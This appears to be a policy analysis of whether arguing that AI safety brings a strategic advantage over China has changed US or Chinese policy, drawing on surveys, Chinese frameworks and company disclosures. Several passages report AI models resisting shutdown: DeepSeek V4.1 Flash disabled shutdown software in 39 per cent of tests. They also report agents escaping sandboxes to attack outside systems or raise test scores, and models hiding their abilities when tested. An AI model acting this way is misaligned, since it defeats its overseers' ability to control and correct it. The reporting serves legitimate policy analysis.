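These dates make it possible to tell whether a company has kept its word, which was difficult in September. But the companies have still only made promises, and they will write the minimum standards themselves. A company could meet every deadline with a weak standard and an undemanding auditor. The best evidence that companies have changed their conduct would be a company delaying a model after an auditor objected to it.

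### The gains by kind of work

| Step | Kind of work | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Security | Officials' dislike of regulation, and companies' wish for a federal tester |
| Research passage in the Action Plan, July 2025 | Reliability | The military's need for predictable systems, perhaps with help from the advantage argument |
| Holding back Mythos, April 2026 | Restraint | Fear of hackers |
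| Executive order, June 2026 | Mostly security | Fear of hackers |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Reliability and security | Break-ins by AI agents, and companies' wish to avoid a law |
| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Security | Foreign and criminal misuse |

The argument can most plausibly be credited with the Action Plan's passage on research, which concerns reliability and was the easiest step for officials to take. Officials' clearest act of restraint was a response to a particular danger, and they didn't turn it into a standing rule. Five months later, the accord let the company that had built a model decide whether to release it, even if the model was dangerous.

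An advocate could reply that the argument prepared officials to listen when the incidents happened. AE Studio's meetings may have taught some of them why a model might deceive its makers, which would have helped them understand the news from Hugging Face. This is plausible but hard to check. If it is true, lawmakers who heard the argument before July 2026 should have responded sooner or supported stronger measures than similar lawmakers who hadn't heard it.

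### Experiments and polls on the message

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that tested related messages. In one experiment, participants read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read a nationalist appeal, a warning that such a race could lead to war, or an appeal to common humanity. Participants then rated two statements: that America should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and that it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

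People who had read the warning about war agreed more with cooperating than with investing. This is mildly encouraging for critics of race language, since it suggests that people can hear about a race and still prefer to restrain it if somebody explains the danger. But the comparison is between two answers from the same group, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds because of the warning. The experiment also dealt with weapons rather than safety research, and took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

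*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This doesn't establish that talk of China would also leave concern about safety intact, because competition with China, unlike a second danger from AI, gives people a reason to accept risk.

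In an experiment published in 2023 as *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories engaged the legislators at least as well as expert information did, which may help explain why the tale of the Patriot battery works on a minister. But the researchers measured engagement through actions such as opening a link, which doesn't show that legislators would vote to address a danger they had read about.

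None of these three experiments compares the advantage argument with another argument for safety and then measures support for research, delay or negotiation. AE Studio's account of its own meetings doesn't provide that comparison either, because the company had no comparable group of lawmakers who heard a different message.

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Some of the support for rules may have come from people who care mainly about their data. The question also didn't mention that a rival might get ahead, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 80 per cent would change their answer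 if Trump reminded them of China.

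## What the argument has achieved in Beijing

Chinese officials were linking AI safety to national development years before AE Studio began lobbying Washington. The government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 also called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still using those words in September 2026, and that he said Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security. An American who tells Chinese officials that safety and progress go together is therefore telling them something they already say. Advocates of the advantage argument could claim a success in Beijing only if officials or companies there did something new about safety to get ahead of America.

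### What "controllable" means to a ruling party

Engineers call a system controllable if its operator can direct it and switch it off. The Communist Party also wants to control what the system tells people. Sheehan writes that China's early AI rules were meant to keep the technology from disrupting existing controls on information. Officials also call technology controllable when no foreign government can cut off its supply. The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, can also mean "secure".

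A model that Huawei built with Zhejiang University shows how far the party's idea of safety can be from alignment. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* that engineers retrained a DeepSeek model to refuse politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. It blocked nearly all of 14 common threats, but only somewhat more than 40 per cent of jailbreaks, or attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. It scored within 1 per cent of the original on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the retraining barely reduced its capabilities. But the results don't show whether the model would deceive its operator or resist being switched off. And a model that served its user perfectly would fail the party's test if it spoke frankly about Taiwan.

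### Loss of control in official documents

On 14 September 2026, the Chinese government issued a new edition of its main guidance on AI risk at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, wrote the new edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the guidance of China's internet regulator.

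Loss of control was already in the first edition, from September 2024, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), though Thorbecke describes it as an addition to this edition. The first edition did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

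The 2026 edition is more concrete. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and of others that hid their abilities when they noticed a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction move beyond human control.

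TC260 makes the promotion of innovation its "first priority" and says that timely prevention of risks will better support development. Ding Xuexiang made the same point at Davos with his comparison to brakes. This argument promises only an absolute advantage, not victory over a rival. A rival does appear in the committee's list of risks, which includes the complaint that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools, so American chip policy would count as a threat to AI safety.

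The framework is guidance, not law. The government has been more specific about agents. In May, three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. At a United Nations meeting in August, the foreign ministry's senior AI official said China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and by December, according to Thorbecke, officials had announced plans for a law covering AI's full life cycle. There is no text yet, so it is unclear whether the law will limit what developers build or only what they offer to the public.

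In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Sheehan's judgement that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, though, and it did not call for slowing down. In the same period, Zhipu said that it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests little fear of an intelligence explosion.

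### What the companies did

Chinese developers had been well behind the leaders on safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put Zhipu (also called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in a second tier, with major gaps in how they disclosed risks. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, were in that tier too. Thorbecke reports a change since then:

| Company | Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
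| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of the gravest risks | Testing, alongside restraint in training |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Testing |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Restraint |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3, then released its weights in stages | Restraint |
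| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its flagship and kept a stronger version closed | Restraint, perhaps for commercial reasons |

According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card, which is a developer's published report on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests.

Tencent also trained Hy4 to find and fix software flaws but not to build hacking tools, Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Internal specialists then found no sign that Hy4 gave users more help with break-ins, or meaningful help with dangerous biological experiments. According to The Standard's article of the same title, the excluded material covered reverse engineering and penetration testing. Defenders use both, so the exclusion probably also made the model less useful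 for some legitimate work.

Filtering the training data makes particular sense for a company that gives its weights away. Users who run a model on their own computers can remove its trained refusals, but adding knowledge the model never had is harder. The US government's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's last model before its staged release, seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but that anyone hosting it could get around its safeguards. A staged release helps only if the company is ready to stop between stages, since it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

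Separately from the assessment DeepSeek commissioned, the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October without the company's involvement. It ran 34 evaluations using the same public access as any customer. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, but Fangcun cautioned that it often appeared to detect that it was being tested.

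Most of the steps in the table involve restraint. The advantage argument does little to explain that restraint, because a company trying to strengthen China against America would be unlikely to make its model worse at hacking.

### The count of 857 models

Thorbecke contrasts these steps with an analysis of 857 Chinese model releases, of which only 3.6 per cent came with a published safety report. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes the count, which covered nine companies from 2021 to 15 September 2026:

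- 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result for that particular model.
- Nine of those, or 1.1 per cent of the total, had the result available by the day of launch.
- 813 had no safety disclosure that the researchers could find.

That leaves 13 releases with some disclosure that didn't meet the standard. SemiAnalysis required a measured result or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It didn't count general statements that a company had tested its model. One test result was enough, so the term "safety report" overstates what was disclosed for some of the 31.

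Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They did not count a flagship model's results toward its other sizes and versions. If a company released one model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest, it would score one out of ten, though a reader might learn a good deal about the other nine from those tests. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their models differently.

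The count measures only publication, and testing may be much more common. China requires developers to register models and have them tested, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a state think tank that also tests Chinese models. The think tank reported that "a domestic reasoning large model" produced far more harmful content under attack, but did not name the model. Withholding the name protects the developer from embarrassment and makes the result almost useless to buyers.

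SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the count can't show how far behind China is. The count also ended before most of the autumn's disclosures. But up to mid-September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, however versions are counted.

### Why officials and companies acted

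The party's desire for control explains why Chinese officials took to the idea of AI that stays under human command, since a party that censors chatbots is unlikely to tolerate agents that ignore orders. It doesn't explain why companies have published more since 2021, because the party wanted control then too, and they were publishing almost nothing. It also doesn't explain why Tencent would publish 81 pages that outsiders can criticise.

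Domestic regulation fits the timing better. Companies saw rules on agents in May, the new framework in September and the prospect of a law after that. Sheehan notes that industry experts help write China's technical standards, so a company with its own tests has a better chance of shaping the compulsory ones. But according to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

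Chinese models spread abroad without such assessments, though foreign customers might want them. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes the spread to permissive licences, aggressive pricing and an ecosystem that encourages collaboration. Export markets may matter more from now on if companies fear that foreign governments will ban models with no safety record. However, none of the five companies is known to have given this as its reason.

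Incidents best explain the timing. On 1 September, six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. Chinese companies had incidents too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, and two months later the company limited its next model's hacking skills. In October, Tencent admitted that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, after researchers found them seeking information from an Alibaba service. Hy4 came out the following month.

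Some of the alarm was about American strength. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. That danger is a reason for China to defend its networks, and perhaps to build a comparable model, but not to make its own models weaker at hacking.

Foreign arguments for AI safety have a plausible route into Chinese policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes an association that represents China in talks with other countries' safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, who know both the foreign debate and the officials at home. But when Singer and colleagues wrote, the association did not appear to be set up to test models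 itself.

Western essays on AI also reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese pieces about four Western essays on superintelligence. Of these pieces, 85 per cent took no position, and the coverage was generally serious and sympathetic. Two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, one of the other two, got a second wave of Chinese coverage a year after it came out because his hedge fund was doing well.

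These readers mostly read about the dangers of AI but little about the rivalry between America and China. All four essays discuss that rivalry, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese pieces mentioned it, nearly always in passing. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The omissions look like self-censorship by editors, though readers may also have been more interested in technology than in geopolitics. So if Western writing made Chinese developers more careful, it was probably much more by describing AI that escapes control than by arguing that whoever prevents this gains an advantage.

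Together, the incidents and the expected rules best explain the autumn's changes, and the party's wish for control made officials ready to respond. No direct evidence links any of the changes to the advantage argument. Such evidence might be a Chinese budget that justified alignment research as a way to overtake America, or a company's statement to investors that its safer model would win customers from OpenAI.

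A diplomatic version of the argument may have more influence in Beijing. China Media Project, which is sceptical of Beijing's promises on safety, writes that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's global standing. In its framework, TC260 wants international safety work to go through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. If poorer countries came to see Beijing as the responsible power in AI, China would gain influence relative to America. But it could gain that standing by hosting meetings and writing rules, whether or not its models behaved any better.

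### How American race language sounds in China

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the language of "winning the AI race" had come to dominate American policy. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) grants that no major power wants to fall behind, but she worries that if both sides see every advance as zero-sum, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when they most need it. She also fears that, with so much mistrust, a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

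Xiao argues for safety on nearly the opposite grounds from the adviser. She asks both governments to act because some dangers cross borders, and presents safety as one of the few subjects they can still cooperate on. An adviser who tells Washington that safety will defeat China makes it harder to present Xiao's argument to Chinese officials, because safety then looks like part of the American campaign.

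Chinese state newspapers have treated the safety argument as a way to keep America ahead. After Amodei proposed his slowdown, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for shutting China out of AI governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily, which saw a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The newspapers had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei did want to restrict China's access to chips and lengthen America's lead. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

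The same suspicion did not stop China's own safety work. The government issued Framework 3.0 on 14 September, the day China Daily's editorial appeared. Race language therefore seems to harm joint action more than each country's own precautions. Editorials are a poor guide to what officials say in private, and Xiao reports that Chinese and American experts have kept meeting quietly to discuss loss of control.

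### The $8.2 billion fund

American advocates have also told their own government that China is ahead on alignment. In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) complain that the Pentagon treats alignment as an afterthought while "China is moving systematically". They first cite the $8.2 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund that Beijing launched in January 2025, then the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" and the Chinese military's interest in systems that stay under command. They conclude that Beijing understands that alignment research speeds up capabilities, while many American policymakers do not.

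They don't write that the fund pays for alignment, though a reader could easily think so. Rosenblatt had been less careful in the Wall Street Journal that June, when he described the money as dedicated to research on centralised control of AI.

The fund exists, and the figure of about 60 billion yuan is correct. But it is an investment partnership whose registered business is buying shares in companies and managing assets. One of its backers is the third phase of the state fund that built up China's chip industry. As the fund's name suggests, its purpose is to develop an industry. Some of the money may reach companies that do safety work, but the fund's stated purpose doesn't mention alignment. The fund is therefore evidence that China is investing heavily in AI, but not that China is racing to align it.

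The rest of the evidence is weak too. The slogan covers censorship and independence from foreign suppliers as well as obedient machines. Every army wants weapons it can control. Chinese companies' publications up to September 2026 hardly suggest a national drive to lead in alignment, although they would not reveal a secret military programme.

### What a supposed Chinese lead does in Washington

The claim that a rival leads in safety research is tempting to make because it could persuade a minister who has resisted every other argument. It presents the research as a gap to close rather than a precaution, and ministers know how to ask for money to close a gap. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had found that the United States was far ahead, but the country still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.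 A false belief about a rival can therefore lead to heavy spending that continues after the belief has been corrected.

Alignment research has fewer powerful friends than missiles did. Let v be what the research is worth to the minister regardless of China, g the extra value of catching up if China leads, p the minister's estimate of the chance that it does, and k the cost. The minister funds the research if:

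v + p · g > k

Suppose v is 60, g is 80 and k is 100. A minister who thinks a Chinese lead is 75 per cent likely will pay, because the research seems worth 120. If a sceptical aide explains what the fund is for and p drops to 25 per cent, the value falls to 80 and the minister cancels the programme. A minister who already put v above 100 would have paid without hearing about the fund. So the only ministers persuaded by the claim are those who will withdraw their support when it fails, and they may then also doubt the adviser's sound arguments.

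An opponent could also use the correction. If China has no lead in alignment, a minister who cares only about the race can conclude that America is already far enough ahead on safety and should spend the money on speed. Even accurate reports of Chinese progress can be used to support different policies. Thorbecke thinks China's growing safety research weakens the American excuse that it can't slow down because of China. To her, Chinese caution gives Washington room for restraint, while Rosenblatt and Berg use the idea of Chinese progress to urge Washington to hurry.
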